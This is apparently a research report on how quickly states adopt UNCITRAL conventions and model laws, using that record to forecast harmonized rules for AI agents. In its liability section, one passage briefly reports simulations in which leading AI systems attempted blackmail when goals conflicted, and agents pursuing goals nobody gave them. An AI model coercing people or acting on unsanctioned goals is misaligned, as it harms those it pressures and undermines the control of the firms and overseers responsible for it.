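# How fast international law harmonizes and what that predicts for AI agent rules

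## What legal harmonization is and which rules for AI agents it would cover

Legal harmonization means making the laws of different states more alike, though not necessarily identical. In trade, it is meant to make foreign law easier to deal with. A company that sells machine parts abroad may have to argue a case before a foreign judge under unfamiliar rules on contracts, payment and defective goods, and it may need a lawyer just to learn what those rules are. Since the end of the nineteenth century, governments have negotiated common texts to reduce such differences, on subjects including sales contracts, arbitration and electronic signatures.

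The same problem now arises with AI agents, systems that can buy, sell and negotiate without a person approving each step. An agent in one country can make a deal within seconds with an agent in another, even though the deal has different legal effects in the two countries. How long governments would need to agree on common rules is partly an empirical question, and a forecast can start from the public record of when states adopted earlier trade texts.

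### Harmonization and its neighbors

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) distinguishes, roughly, between harmonization, which modifies domestic laws to make cross-border deals more predictable, and unification, in which states adopt one common standard. For example, English judges have long treated a contract as made when the letter of acceptance is posted, while under German law it is made when the letter arrives. If either country changed its rule so that fewer cases came out differently, that would be harmonization, whereas enacting the same rule in both would be unification. Estrella Faria (2023), a senior UNCITRAL lawyer, uses "harmonization" for both. The wider sense suits any attempt to measure the speed of harmonization, since a parliament that copies a common text with a few changes has still moved its law closer to other countries' laws.

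Two other arrangements leave the differences between national laws in place. Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rule but accepts what the other has approved, so a machine that passes one country's safety inspection can be sold in the other without a second inspection. Choice-of-law rules determine only which country's law a judge applies, such as the law of the seller's home country. Kozuka (2007) points out in *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law* that completely unifying domestic law would make choice-of-law rules unnecessary. Some scholars consider common choice-of-law rules a second-best solution because, although the parties can predict which law will govern their dispute, that law may still be a bad one for them.

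### Who drafts the common texts

Three intergovernmental organizations specialize in drafting common rules of private law, the law that governs dealings between people and companies. The oldest is the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which grew out of a meeting of 13 states in 1893 and now has 93 members (92 states and the European Union). It works on which court may hear a cross-border dispute, which country's law applies, and whether other countries will enforce the judgment. The International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT) dates from 1926 and has 65 member states. According to UNIDROIT's *Overview*, the institute mainly writes substantive rules and deals with choice of law only incidentally. In a dispute over late delivery, for example, an HCCH text would determine which country's law applies, while a UNIDROIT text would provide the rule on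 late delivery itself.

UNCITRAL, the youngest of the three, also writes mostly substantive rules. The UN General Assembly created it in 1966, after a report by the legal scholar Clive Schmitthoff found that harmonization was slow for the time and effort states had put into it. According to Estrella Faria, Schmitthoff mainly blamed the difficulty of changing national laws and practices, and drafting bodies that had too few members and too little authority. In 1965 the Hague Conference had 24 members and UNIDROIT 43, most of them in Europe and the Americas. UNCITRAL addressed the membership problem by drawing its members from every region. The General Assembly elects them, and their number has grown from 29 states to 70. Other states may attend and speak as observers. UNCITRAL could do much less about the difficulty of changing national laws, because each country's legislature still has to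 act.

### From draft to binding law

*The UNCITRAL Guide* (UNCITRAL, 2007) describes how UNCITRAL produces a text. A working group of government delegates, usually meeting once or twice a year, prepares a draft. The delegates work by consensus, trying to meet every concern without giving any single state a veto. The draft then goes to the full Commission, which meets once a year.

The next step depends on the type of instrument. A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that join it. They must accept all of it, unless the convention permits a reservation, which lets a state opt out of a particular provision. A model law is a template for legislation that a parliament may enact whole, in part or with changes. When governments are not ready to agree on one rule, UNCITRAL can instead issue a legislative guide, which sets out recommendations and possible solutions. UNCITRAL also writes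 rules, such as its Arbitration Rules, that companies can put into their contracts without action by any state.

The most recent UNCITRAL convention shows how long a treaty can take even when nothing goes wrong. It covers negotiable cargo documents, which are paper or electronic records that stand for goods in transit and let a trader sell the goods or borrow against them before they arrive. Sea transport has long had such a document, the bill of lading, but rail, road and air transport generally have not. UNCITRAL finalized the draft in July 2025 after three years of work, according to UN Information Service's *Draft UN Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents* (2025). The General Assembly approved the text that December. UN documents also call this approval "adoption", though it does not bind any state. Ten months later, on 26 October 2026, 26 states signed the convention in Accra, Ghana,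 according to China Daily's *China, 25 other countries sign UN convention on negotiable cargo documents* (2026).

None of those signatures made the convention binding. United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a signature subject to ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges it, in good faith, to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which it normally does only after obtaining whatever approval its own constitution requires. A state that never signed can consent in one step, by accession. Under article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents* (2025), the convention enters into force 180 days after the tenth state has ratified or acceded. Had ten states done so on the day of the ceremony, the convention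 would have begun to bind them on 24 April 2027, nearly five years after drafting started. The real date will almost certainly be later, since China's vice-commerce minister spoke at the ceremony of domestic approval procedures still to complete.

The number of states that must join a convention before it enters into force varies. UNCITRAL set it at three for its 2005 convention on electronic communications, ten for its 1980 convention on the sale of goods and twenty for its 1978 convention on carriage by sea. A convention can therefore be in force and still bind very few states, so the number of states that have joined is a better measure of how far it has spread than whether it is in force.

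A model law goes through fewer steps than a convention. UNCITRAL finalizes it at an annual session, with no diplomatic conference to follow, and the General Assembly usually recommends that states consider it. The text has no legal effect in a state until the legislature enacts it, and it has no signatories, ratification threshold or common starting date. UNCITRAL asks legislatures to make as few changes as possible and publishes a guide to enactment with most of its model laws, but it cannot prevent changes. It considers model laws easier to negotiate than conventions, and more widely acceptable, because states can adapt them.

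Ratifying a convention, acceding to it and enacting a law based on a model law all count as adoption. The counts are less reliable for model laws. UNCITRAL updates its lists when it learns of a new enactment, so the lists may omit statutes that nobody reports.

### What an AI agent is

Most harmonization brings long-established practices closer together. UNCITRAL's guide also describes a "preventive" kind, in which states agree on principles for a new technology or business practice before their national laws diverge. The guide's example is electronic commerce, and rules for AI agents are an obvious candidate for the same approach.

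An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, towards a goal without a person approving each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) contrasts agents with AI that returns one output for each request. An agent can carry out a long sequence of actions, using outside tools and adapting its plan, while people check on it only occasionally.

In law, "agent" already meant a person whom someone else, the principal, has authorized to act on their behalf. This legal meaning is easily confused with the technical one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a system can meet the technical definition without being a legal person or having legal authority to act for anyone. Software can thus do the work of a human purchasing agent even though none of the law that makes human agents accountable clearly applies to it.

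Governments have no agreed definition either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites the view that no clear legal definition of agentic AI existed at the end of 2025, and quotes a working definition from Singapore that refers to systems "using AI agents" but leaves "AI agents" undefined. *Mind The Gap* (2026) collects official descriptions that differ considerably in the abilities they attribute to the software. A European Commission report describes agentic AI as reasoning and making judgment calls, while the British data protection regulator refers more cautiously to "mimicking some types of reasoning and planning". *Mind The Gap* objects to this vocabulary because it draws regulators towards a system's supposed judgment and away from the permissions and software interfaces that determine what it can do. This is a good objection for drafting purposes, because two courts could easily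 disagree about whether the same program "reasons", but they can check whether it can place an order without anyone's approval.

### An order for 20,000 bearings

A pump maker in one country might use an AI agent to buy its parts. The firm needs 200 bearings, and its agent finds a manufacturer in another country that also sells through an AI agent. The two agents exchange offers and, within a minute, agree on a price, a delivery date and a quantity of 20,000. The manufacturer starts production that night, and nobody at the pump maker notices the quantity until the invoice arrives.

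The two companies will first argue about contract law, over whether the order is binding and whose order it is. Nobody at the pump maker wanted 20,000 bearings, and perhaps nobody at the manufacturer knew about the sale. One country's law might hold the pump maker to the order because it chose to buy through the agent, while another's might release it because the quantity was a plain mistake that the seller should have spotted. Rules of attribution determine whose act the order was. In 2024, UNCITRAL finalized a Model Law on Automated Contracting for deals of this kind, including those that machines conclude with each other (UN Information Service, 2024).

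Liability rules decide who pays for harm, and their result can differ from that of contract law. If the order is valid, the pump maker has to pay for it but may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent or the developer of the AI model inside it. If the order is void, the manufacturer has bought steel and perhaps turned away another customer, and it will look for somebody to cover the loss. The simplest rule would make the firm that used the agent pay in every such case. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding principals accountable cannot be enough on its own, because AI agents already act on goals that no one gave them and that no one fully controls. Its evidence includes simulations in which leading systems, faced with conflicting goals, sometimes attempted blackmail. A wrong quantity on an order form is very different from blackmail, but it raises a similar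 difficulty, because a firm that must pay for an agent's errors can prevent only those it can foresee.

Rules on identity and payment cover how others recognize the agent. Before accepting the order, the manufacturer would like to know which company is responsible for the buyer's software and whether the software is authorized to place an order of this size. The pump maker's bank needs to know whether to release the money. Diplomats face a similar problem. In its notice about the Accra ceremony, the United Nations (2026) reminded governments that anyone other than a head of state, head of government or foreign minister must present a document known as "full powers" before signing a treaty for a state. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registration and identification regimes for AI agents. But a register in the pump maker's country would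 do little for a foreign manufacturer unless the manufacturer's country accepted its entries, so mutual recognition may matter more here than identical wording.

Safety rules apply before anything has gone wrong. They might require the supplier to test the agent on unusual orders, or the pump maker to cap the agent's spending and have an employee confirm any purchase above a certain sum. Either precaution could have stopped the order for 20,000 bearings. A regulator can enforce these rules even if nobody has lost money, and the two companies cannot waive them by agreement, although they can often waive rules of contract.

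These four groups of rules may converge at different speeds, partly because not all of them have an international body to draft them. Contract rules have UNCITRAL, which decided in July 2026 to do further work on automated contracting, digital payments and digital platforms, according to UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*. Safety rules are mostly public law, whereas UNCITRAL describes its field as the law that applies to private parties in international transactions, and UNIDROIT enters public law only occasionally, where it is hard to separate from private law. The adoption record of trade texts is therefore most relevant to whether the pump maker is bound by its order, and least relevant to what tests its agent should have passed.

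## How long states have taken to adopt trade conventions and model laws

UNCITRAL publishes a status list for each of its texts, giving the date each state joined a convention or the year each legislature passed a law based on a model law. The New York Convention of 1958, an arbitration treaty older than UNCITRAL, has a similar list. These lists can be used to measure how fast trade law has harmonized, although UNCITRAL keeps them for lawyers rather than for statistical work, and some of the dates are misleading.

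### Three ways to measure speed

Drafting time runs from the start of formal work to the final text, and the start is often debatable. The New York Convention obliges courts to enforce the decisions of foreign arbitrators, the private judges whom companies choose to settle a dispute. The encyclopedia article *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* dates the first draft, by the International Chamber of Commerce, to 1953, five years before a diplomatic conference finished the text in June 1958. But according to the United Nations treaty record of the same name, governments called that conference only in May 1956, which would make the drafting time two years. The possible starting dates are even further apart for the 1980 convention on the international sale of goods (CISG). UNCITRAL worked on it for 12 years, starting at its first session in 1968, but traces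 the effort back to the beginning of the twentieth century.

The years from final text to entry into force are easier to count, but they depend heavily on how many ratifications the convention requires. The Rotterdam Rules, a 2008 convention on carrying goods by sea, need 20 parties and have five, according to UNCITRAL, so they are not in force. If they had needed only three, like the 2005 convention on electronic communications, they would have met that threshold in January 2014. Model laws have no entry into force, so this measure can't be used to compare them with conventions.

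The most useful measure is the number of years until the 10th, 30th and 50th state adopts a text, because it works for both conventions and model laws. Adoption by a 10th state shows that interest extends beyond the keenest governments. Fifty states are about a quarter of the 193 members of the United Nations. Counting starts in the year UNCITRAL finalized a model law, or the year a diplomatic conference or the General Assembly approved a convention.

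### The adoption rate and the shape of the curve

The adoption rate is the number of states that adopt a text in a given year, divided by the number that had not adopted it when the year began. Unlike a count of adopters, it shows how likely the remaining states are to follow. In 2002, for example, seven of the 174 current UN members that had not yet enacted UNCITRAL's model law on electronic commerce did so, a rate of 4.0%. In 2012, one of the remaining 142 did, a rate of 0.7%. Single years vary this much by chance, so a five-year average is more informative.

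A text can gain about the same number of new states every year. The adoption rate, meaning the share of remaining states that adopt in a given year, must then rise as their number shrinks. If there are 100 states and three adopt each year, the rate is 3% at first and 6% once 50 are left. If the rate stays constant, the yearly number of adoptions slowly falls.

An S-curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattens. Adoptions can follow this curve when states copy one another, because each adoption makes the next more likely until few states are left to adopt. This pattern makes early forecasts difficult, since a text with four adoptions after five years could be early in an S-curve or could be failing.

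### Electronic commerce and arbitration

The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce gives electronic messages the same legal standing as paper. UNCITRAL lists laws based on or influenced by it in 88 states. The 1985 Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration regulates how arbitrators are appointed, how they conduct a case and when a court may intervene. UNCITRAL lists 93 states for it. Many states appear on these lists more than once because a province, territory or free zone has its own statute. The totals below use the earliest year listed for each state and count to the end of the calendar year. These totals, and the other counts, intervals and rates based on status lists, are this report's own calculations.

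| States that had adopted after | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years | Listed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce (1996) | 19 | 35 | 51 | 65 | 81 | 88 |
| Arbitration (1985) | 4 | 14 | 26 | 40 | 59 | 93 |

Nineteen states passed electronic commerce legislation in the first five years, and 14 to 16 more did so in each five-year period after that until 2021. A straight line fits these totals only slightly better than a constant adoption rate does. With 193 states, and 2.1% of those remaining legislating each year, the totals at five-year intervals would have been 19, 37, 53, 67 and 79. At a rate this low, the two patterns take decades to become visibly different.

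Adoption of the arbitration model law looks more like the lower half of an S-curve. Only Canada, Cyprus, the United States and the United Kingdom had adopted it by the end of 1990, and the last two counted only because of laws in California, Connecticut, Texas and Scotland. The average adoption rate was 0.4% a year in the first five years, 1.1% in the next five and 2.6% between 2006 and 2010. It then fell to 1.4% before rising above 2% again, so the curve has not flattened as a textbook S-curve would. The tenth state adopted the law in 1994, nine years after UNCITRAL finished the text, while the electronic commerce model law reached its tenth state after four years.

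These rates are based on 193 states for every year. The UN had fewer members in 1985, so the early arbitration rates are slightly too low. Using each year's membership would change the figures a little, but the acceleration would remain.

### How the lists distort the count

A more serious problem is that the date of a later amendment can replace the date of a state's original law. UNCITRAL gives 2010 as Singapore's year for the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, with a note that the statute amends earlier legislation based on the same model. Menon (2010), in *Statement by Ambassador Vanu Gopala Menon*, told the United Nations that Singapore had been the first country to implement the model law, so it must have acted by 1999, the earliest year on the list. All of Australia's entries, which begin in 2010, carry the same note.

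Other records supply some of the lost dates. The International Trade Centre's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce* lists earlier years for Jordan (2001), Bahrain (2002), Belize (2003), Antigua and Barbuda (2006) and Fiji (2008). Thailand and Sri Lanka named their original statutes, from 2001 and 2006, in declarations that UNCITRAL reproduces with the list of parties to its electronic communications convention. Moving these seven states and Singapore to their earlier dates changes the totals to 22, 42, 58, 70 and 81.

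The correction changes the shape of the curve more than its end point. The number of new states per five-year period now falls steadily, from 22 to 20, 16, 12 and 11, so the curve no longer looks like a straight line. The adoption rate falls gradually from a peak of about 2.5% to 1.9%. The 30th state now adopts in 2002 rather than 2005, and the 50th in 2009 rather than 2011. The best reading is that the electronic commerce law spread quickly at first and has gradually slowed, although adding the original dates for Australia and Paraguay, which are still missing here, would shift the numbers slightly again.

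The arbitration list has the same defect. Eleven of the states it dates after 1995, including Ireland, New Zealand and Malaysia, have a note about earlier legislation. The notes are also incomplete. A UNCITRAL status note from around 2001 reports new arbitration laws in Greece and South Korea, but the current list dates their laws to 2023 and 2016, and only South Korea's entry mentions an earlier law. If Greece and all eleven others had first legislated by 1995, the ten-year total would be 26 instead of 14, still well below the 35 for electronic commerce. The arbitration law's slow start is therefore probably real, though less extreme than the list suggests.

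UNCITRAL also counts adoptions generously. It includes laws "influenced by" a model, even if the legislature departed from the text. The United States is on the electronic commerce list because its states enacted a uniform act that American drafters wrote, and Canada is there for a similar reason. The United Kingdom counts through Bermuda, Jersey and other territories, although Parliament enacted no such law for the country itself. Without these three and the five other states whose laws UNCITRAL describes only as influenced by the model, the total falls from 88 to 80. On the arbitration list, China counts only through Hong Kong and Macao.

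Reporting is slow as well as incomplete. In its annual status note for 2024, UNCITRAL (2025) recorded a Costa Rican insolvency law from 2021. Other recent laws are probably still missing, which makes any adoption curve look flatter in its last few years than it should. The electronic commerce list shows only seven states for 2022 to 2025, but this is weak evidence that adoption has slowed.

Dates for conventions are more reliable than dates for model laws, because a state must deposit a formal document, but the deposit can come long after the political decision. The Institute of International Commercial Law (2024) reports that Rwanda passed a law authorizing accession to the CISG in 2013 and deposited the document in 2023. Ethiopia passed its law in 2020 and had not deposited its document by the end of 2024.

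New states create a second difficulty. Of the 97 parties that UNCITRAL lists for the CISG, eight are successors of Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia, and most of them confirmed years later a commitment that already covered their territory. The list no longer includes the two predecessors. *Contracts for the International Sale of Goods*, a guide from Cook County, Illinois, says that the convention first entered into force for 11 countries, but the current list shows only ten with the original date because Yugoslavia is missing. The tenth ratification falls on 11 December 1986 with or without Yugoslavia, since China, Italy and the United States all ratified that day.

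### The record of twelve texts

The next table applies the measures to six conventions and six model laws. The figures are rounded to whole years. UNCITRAL's status lists omit the start of drafting, so that column has an entry only where another document gives the date. A dash in the other columns means that too few states have adopted the text or, for a model law, that it has no entry into force.

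| Text | Drafting | Entry into force | 10th state | 30th state | 50th state | States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Convention (1958) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 172 |
| Hamburg Rules (1978) | | 15 | 6 | 27 | – | 36 |
| CISG (1980) | 12 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 97 |
| Electronic Communications Convention (2005) | 4 | 7 | 13 | – | – | 21 |
| Rotterdam Rules (2008) | | – | – | – | – | 5 |
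| Singapore Convention on Mediation (2018) | | 2 | 3 | – | – | 23 |
| Model law: arbitration (1985) | | – | 9 | 16 | 23 | 93 |
| Model law: electronic commerce (1996) | | – | 4 | 9 | 15 | 88 |
| Model law: cross-border insolvency (1997) | | – | about 9 | 18 | by 2024 | 60 (end of 2024) |
| Model law: electronic signatures (2001) | | – | 5 | 12 | – | 40 |
| Model law: electronic transferable records (2017) | at least 4 | – | 7 | – | – | 13 |
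| Model law: identity management (2022) | 6 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The New York Convention has the most parties by far. According to *Contracting States*, the list on the convention's website, 33 of today's 172 parties joined in its first ten years. Only 18 joined in the second decade and 22 in the third, but 42 joined between 1988 and 1998, including some newly formed states. The convention reached half its present membership only in July 1992, 34 years after it was adopted. In the 1970s, it would have seemed to be running out of states willing to join. Part of the later growth reflects the increase in the number of countries, since the UN had about 80 members in 1958.

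Adoption of the CISG roughly followed an S-curve. The convention had six parties after five years, 23 after ten and 43 after 15. Growth then slowed, with 56 parties after 20 years and 65 after 25. At 15 years it had slightly more parties than the New York Convention had at the same age, though it started far more slowly.

States have been slow to join shipping conventions. The Hamburg Rules of 1978, which set out a sea carrier's liability for lost or damaged cargo, did not enter into force until November 1992. UNCITRAL now lists 36 parties. Ecuador signed the rules on the day they opened for signature, 31 March 1978, and ratified them in July 2025. The Rotterdam Rules were meant to replace these older regimes with a single set of rules for door-to-door transport. Spain became the first party in January 2011 (UN Information Service, *Spain ratifies the United Nations Convention on Contracts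 for the International Carriage*, 2011), and Benin became the fifth and latest in November 2019.

The Electronic Communications Convention confirms that companies can make international contracts electronically. UNCITRAL's working group began drafting it in March 2002, and the General Assembly approved it in late 2005. Adoption was much slower than drafting. The convention entered into force in March 2013, after the Dominican Republic became the third party (UN Information Service, *The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications*, 2012). It reached ten parties in July 2018 and had 21 by the end of 2025.

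The Singapore Convention on Mediation makes mediated settlements between companies enforceable in other countries. The encyclopedia article *Singapore Mediation Convention* reports that 46 states signed it on the opening day in August 2019, a record. UNCITRAL's list dates the tenth party to May 2022, less than three and a half years after the General Assembly approved the text. UNCITRAL's *Mauritius ratifies the Singapore Convention on Mediation* (2026) announced the 23rd party in August 2026. Still, only 16 of the 46 first-day signatories have ratified the convention in seven years.

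Adoptions of the model law on cross-border insolvency rose too suddenly for a smooth curve to have predicted. The law helps courts cooperate when a bankrupt company has assets in several countries. In October 2005, the United States became only the ninth jurisdiction to adopt it, according to the UN Information Service's *United States Adopts UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency* (2005). UNCITRAL had finished the text more than eight years earlier. In 2015, the 17 African states that make their business law together all adopted it at once, which brought the total to more than 30 jurisdictions.

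By contrast, adoption of the electronic signatures law, which sets out when an electronic signature is as good as one on paper, stalled after 2014. UNCITRAL's list shows 34 adopting states by the end of that year, none in the next five years and six since. The list oddly includes Peru, whose law dates from 2000, a year before UNCITRAL finalized the model.

The model law on electronic transferable records allows digital versions of documents that entitle the holder to goods or money, such as bills of lading and bills of exchange. Comité Maritime International's *Carriage of Goods by Sea* lists UNCITRAL working group sessions on the subject from May 2013, so drafting took at least four years. Five years after adoption, seven states had legislation, and by mid-2026 UNCITRAL listed 13. Some of the 13 have adopted it only in part. China's law covers only bills of lading, Mauritius's covers only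 bills of exchange, and the United Arab Emirates is counted because of one financial free zone in Abu Dhabi.

The most recent model law in the table covers identity management (the digital services that establish who somebody is online) and related trust services such as electronic seals. UNCITRAL gave its working group the task in 2016 and considered the finished draft in 2022. No state had enacted it as of UNCITRAL's September overview (UNCITRAL, 2026). That is a poor start but not a hopeless one, since the arbitration law had only three adopting states after four years.

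The number of states that join a convention early is generally a weak guide to how many eventually will. Five years after approval, the New York Convention had 25 of its current parties, the CISG had six, and the Electronic Communications Convention and the Rotterdam Rules had two each. The New York Convention went on to be widely adopted, but of the slow starters, the CISG now has 97 parties and the Rotterdam Rules have five.

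### Whether model laws spread faster than conventions

The table shows little sign that model laws spread faster than conventions, even though they skip signature and ratification and let each parliament make changes. The five conventions that have reached ten states took between two and 13 years to do so, with a median of six, while the five model laws that have reached ten took between four and nine, with a median of seven. The ranges for reaching 30 states also overlap. The CISG and the New York Convention both reached 50 states faster than the model law on arbitration, but a little more slowly than the one on electronic commerce.

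With so few texts on such different subjects, a modest advantage for either conventions or model laws could easily be hidden. Lawyers write about the CISG and the New York Convention because so many states joined them, so a forecast based only on well-known treaties would be far too optimistic. UNCITRAL's overview covers 12 of its own conventions, and four have never entered into force: those on international bills of exchange (1988), transport terminals (1991) and receivables (2001), and the Rotterdam Rules.

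Model laws can fail too, but less visibly. A convention that misses its ratification threshold is still listed as a treaty not yet in force, whereas a neglected model law can easily be left off such lists. The same overview has no column for the model laws on credit transfers (1992), insolvency-related judgments (2018) or enterprise group insolvency (2019), and UNCITRAL's 2024 status note reports no action on any of them that year.

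The electronic texts allow a closer comparison because UNCITRAL wrote a model law and a convention on overlapping subjects within a decade. Thirty-five states had enacted the model law ten years after UNCITRAL finished it, while seven had joined the Electronic Communications Convention ten years after the General Assembly approved it. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because UNCITRAL counts laws that merely resemble the model law but requires formal consent for the convention. Many states had also modernized their statutes by 2005 and had less reason to do more.

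Many states have adopted the convention's content without joining it. UNCITRAL (2023) estimated that more than 20 had enacted its provisions in domestic law, while 18 were parties. According to the notes to the electronic commerce list, 33 states now have national legislation that includes the convention's substantive provisions, and 25 of these are not parties. Adding those 25 to the 21 parties gives 46 states, more than double the membership. The 25 have treated the convention as a model law. Their courts will apply similar rules, but these states have made no promise to other states and can repeal the rules at any time.

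For forecasting adoption, the choice between a convention and a model law seems to matter less than the specific instrument. Over its first 25 years, the electronic commerce law's adoption rate averaged a little over 2% a year, compared with about 1.6% for the CISG and 1.4% for the arbitration law. The Electronic Communications Convention has averaged about 0.6% over 20 years, or somewhat more if enactment without ratification counts, and the Rotterdam Rules less than 0.2%. Rates vary far more within each type than between the types, and most of that variation must come from the subject and from what states stand to gain.

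### Ratification of treaties in general

Researchers who study larger numbers of treaties use survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine for measuring the time until an event, such as a patient's death in a drug trial. In treaty research the event is ratification, so a state "survives" until it ratifies. The main advantage of these methods is that they can include states that have not ratified by the end of the study. The calculation uses the time over which researchers observed those states, even though nobody knows when, or whether, they will ratify.

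The Rotterdam Rules show why this is necessary. Four of their 25 signatories have ratified, after an average of 4.1 years. The other 21 have waited for more than a decade, most of them for 17 years, and may never ratify. Averages that count only completed ratifications always understate how long signatories take, and the bias is greatest for the least successful treaties.

Schulz and Levick (2023), in *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation*, tested whether Latin American governments sign treaties and then fail to ratify them more often than others do. They applied survival analysis to the behavior of 179 states toward 245 multilateral agreements deposited with the UN Secretary-General between 1945 and 2018. They found no difference between Latin America and North America and Europe combined, even after controlling for the treaty's subject and importance and for each state's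 legal tradition, political regime, wealth and power. Gaps between signing and ratifying appeared to be larger in East Asia, Africa and the English-speaking Caribbean.

*Constitutional pluralism or constitutional unity* (2010) examined how fast and in what order states ratified 32 agreements between 1945 and 2007. Most of these concern human rights or the basic rules of relations between states, but they include the founding agreements of the world trade system. The study found no quick or uniform movement towards a common order. It describes a "multi-speed globe" in which the pace varies with a state's region and type of political regime but does not differ between old and new states.

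Both studies, like the trade record, show that no single speed applies to every state, but neither gives a number that transfers easily to trade conventions. *Constitutional pluralism or constitutional unity* mainly covers agreements with a different purpose from commercial law, and governments may ratify a human rights treaty for reasons unrelated to trade. Schulz and Levick measure time from signature, but many parties to trade conventions never signed them. Of the 97 parties to the CISG, only 16 signed it before ratifying, 8 are successor states, and the other 73 joined without signing first.

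Signature is also a poor predictor of ratification over short periods. All 24 signatories of the New York Convention eventually ratified it, but Pakistan, which signed in December 1958, did not ratify until July 2005. Eight of the 18 signatories of the Electronic Communications Convention have ratified it so far, and Iran took 18 years to do so. The 26 signatures on the new cargo documents convention are therefore weak evidence of when it will receive its tenth ratification.

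UNCITRAL's lists add context to Schulz and Levick's finding about the English-speaking Caribbean. All 12 independent states in the region, counting Belize and Guyana, have enacted legislation based on the electronic commerce model law. Only Guyana and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have joined the CISG, and only Belize has joined the Electronic Communications Convention. A region can therefore look slow in a study of treaties even when all its states have enacted legislation based on a model law, and a reference class made up only of treaties would miss this.

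## Whether adopting the same text produces the same law

UNCITRAL's lists show which states have adopted a text. They don't show how much closer a state's law has come to other states' laws, because convergence can mean that statutes contain the same words, that courts reach the same outcomes, or that companies use the same rules in their contracts.

A text can do well on the first of these and badly on the other two. Suppose the pump maker's country and the manufacturer's country both enact, in the same words, a rule that an AI agent's order binds the buyer unless the seller should have noticed a mistake. A judge in one country may think that any seller would have questioned an order for 20,000 bearings, while a judge in the other sees nothing odd about it. And if the law lets the parties exclude the rule and the manufacturer's standard terms do so, neither judge will apply it.

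### Words in the statute book

The best data on how much of a shared text states keep are for the arbitration model law. *Unbundling the State* (Allen 2023) studies what happened to countries' courts after they enacted it. Its appendix uses Binder's 2010 coding to report the share of enacting states that kept each of 11 key features. All the states kept the definition of an arbitration agreement, the rules for appointing arbitrators and the arbitrators' power to rule on their own jurisdiction. The lowest figures were 95% for the limits on challenging an award, 93% for the grounds on which a court may refuse to enforce one, and 91% for the duty to enforce it. The percentages for all 11 features imply that between 73% and 91% of the states kept every one.

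A state counts as keeping a provision even if its statute reaches "a similar result" in different language. The percentages therefore measure how similar the rules are, and the wording could vary much more. Departures are most common in the provisions on what judges should do with an award. Some legislatures may have left these out because the New York Convention already covers enforcement.

Some countries that adopted the insolvency model law changed one of its central features. Under the model, an administrator appointed in the bankrupt company's home country can ask a foreign court to recognize the bankruptcy. Recognition automatically freezes creditors' claims on the company's assets in the foreign country. Mevorach (2011), in *On the Road to Universalism*, notes that Japan and South Korea left out the automatic freeze, so the administrator has to apply for one. Mexico's freeze stops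 creditors from seizing assets but lets them go on suing, whereas the American freeze is broad. Canada dropped the model's limits on local bankruptcy proceedings opened after recognition. South Africa and the British Virgin Islands passed their laws in 2000 and 2003 but had not brought them into force by 2011, although UNCITRAL listed both as having adopted the text.

Variation is greater still in electronic commerce. For *End-to-End Trade Digitalisation* (2025), the ICLRC, a Russian legal research center, asked experts to compare the laws of 12 countries and the European Union with UNCITRAL's texts, provision by provision. Ten of the 13 follow UNCITRAL's principle that the law should not favor any one technology for electronic messages. Only three follow its rule on recognizing foreign electronic signatures, while nine have a different rule. On attribution, two follow UNCITRAL, three have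 their own rule and eight have no specific rule.

The center did not verify the experts' answers, and it acknowledges that the line between UNCITRAL's approach and an alternative is vague. Its 13 jurisdictions also include some that never enacted a given text, such as the United Kingdom, which did not enact the electronic commerce law. Even so, the pattern is discouraging for trade, because agreement is widest on a general principle and much narrower on whether to recognize a signature from abroad.

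### What courts do with the words

No international court hears appeals on the meaning of UNCITRAL's texts. The CISG and the insolvency model law both require judges to consider the text's international origin and the need for uniformity, but each country's courts decide for themselves how to do so.

Mevorach tested how far courts in different countries agree by collecting 195 corporate insolvency cases from eight countries, decided by the end of 2010. Courts recognized the foreign bankruptcy in 186, or 95%. The nine exceptions were all American, and in two the parties had agreed to drop the request. Only one refusal rested even partly on public policy, the ground a court would be expected to use to protect local creditors.

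After recognizing a foreign insolvency proceeding, a court has discretion to give further help. The most far-reaching forms of help are sending local assets abroad for distribution, applying the foreign country's insolvency law and enforcing its court orders.

| Country | Cases with recognition | Any discretionary help | Most far-reaching help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 137 | 78 | 58 |
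| United Kingdom | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| Canada | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Australia | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mexico | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 186 | 108 | 67 |

Courts agreed almost completely on whether to recognize a foreign bankruptcy but much less on what help to give afterward. American courts gave the most far-reaching help in 42% of their cases and British courts in 12%. Part of that gap may come from missing records, since Mevorach had no information about discretionary help in 44 cases. The numbers for the last five countries are too small to compare.

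The Japanese and Korean cases show that a change in wording only sometimes changes the result. Courts there ordered a freeze in all five cases, though their statutes had made it optional. But when a Japanese court recognized an American bankruptcy in the *Azabu Tatemono* case, nobody asked it to give effect to the American cancellation of the company's debts, probably because the Japanese statute does not list that kind of help. A second bankruptcy then opened in Japan to deal with local claims.

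Researchers disagree about how to read such numbers. Leong found that American courts gave the most far-reaching help in about half of the cases studied and concluded that they were protecting local interests. Mevorach found a similar share and called it progress. Leong judged courts against a standard of always deferring to the foreign proceedings, which few could meet because many cases do not call for that much help. In *When Deference Makes a Difference*, Weinberg Crocco (2019) later agreed with Mevorach, finding that American courts generally defer.

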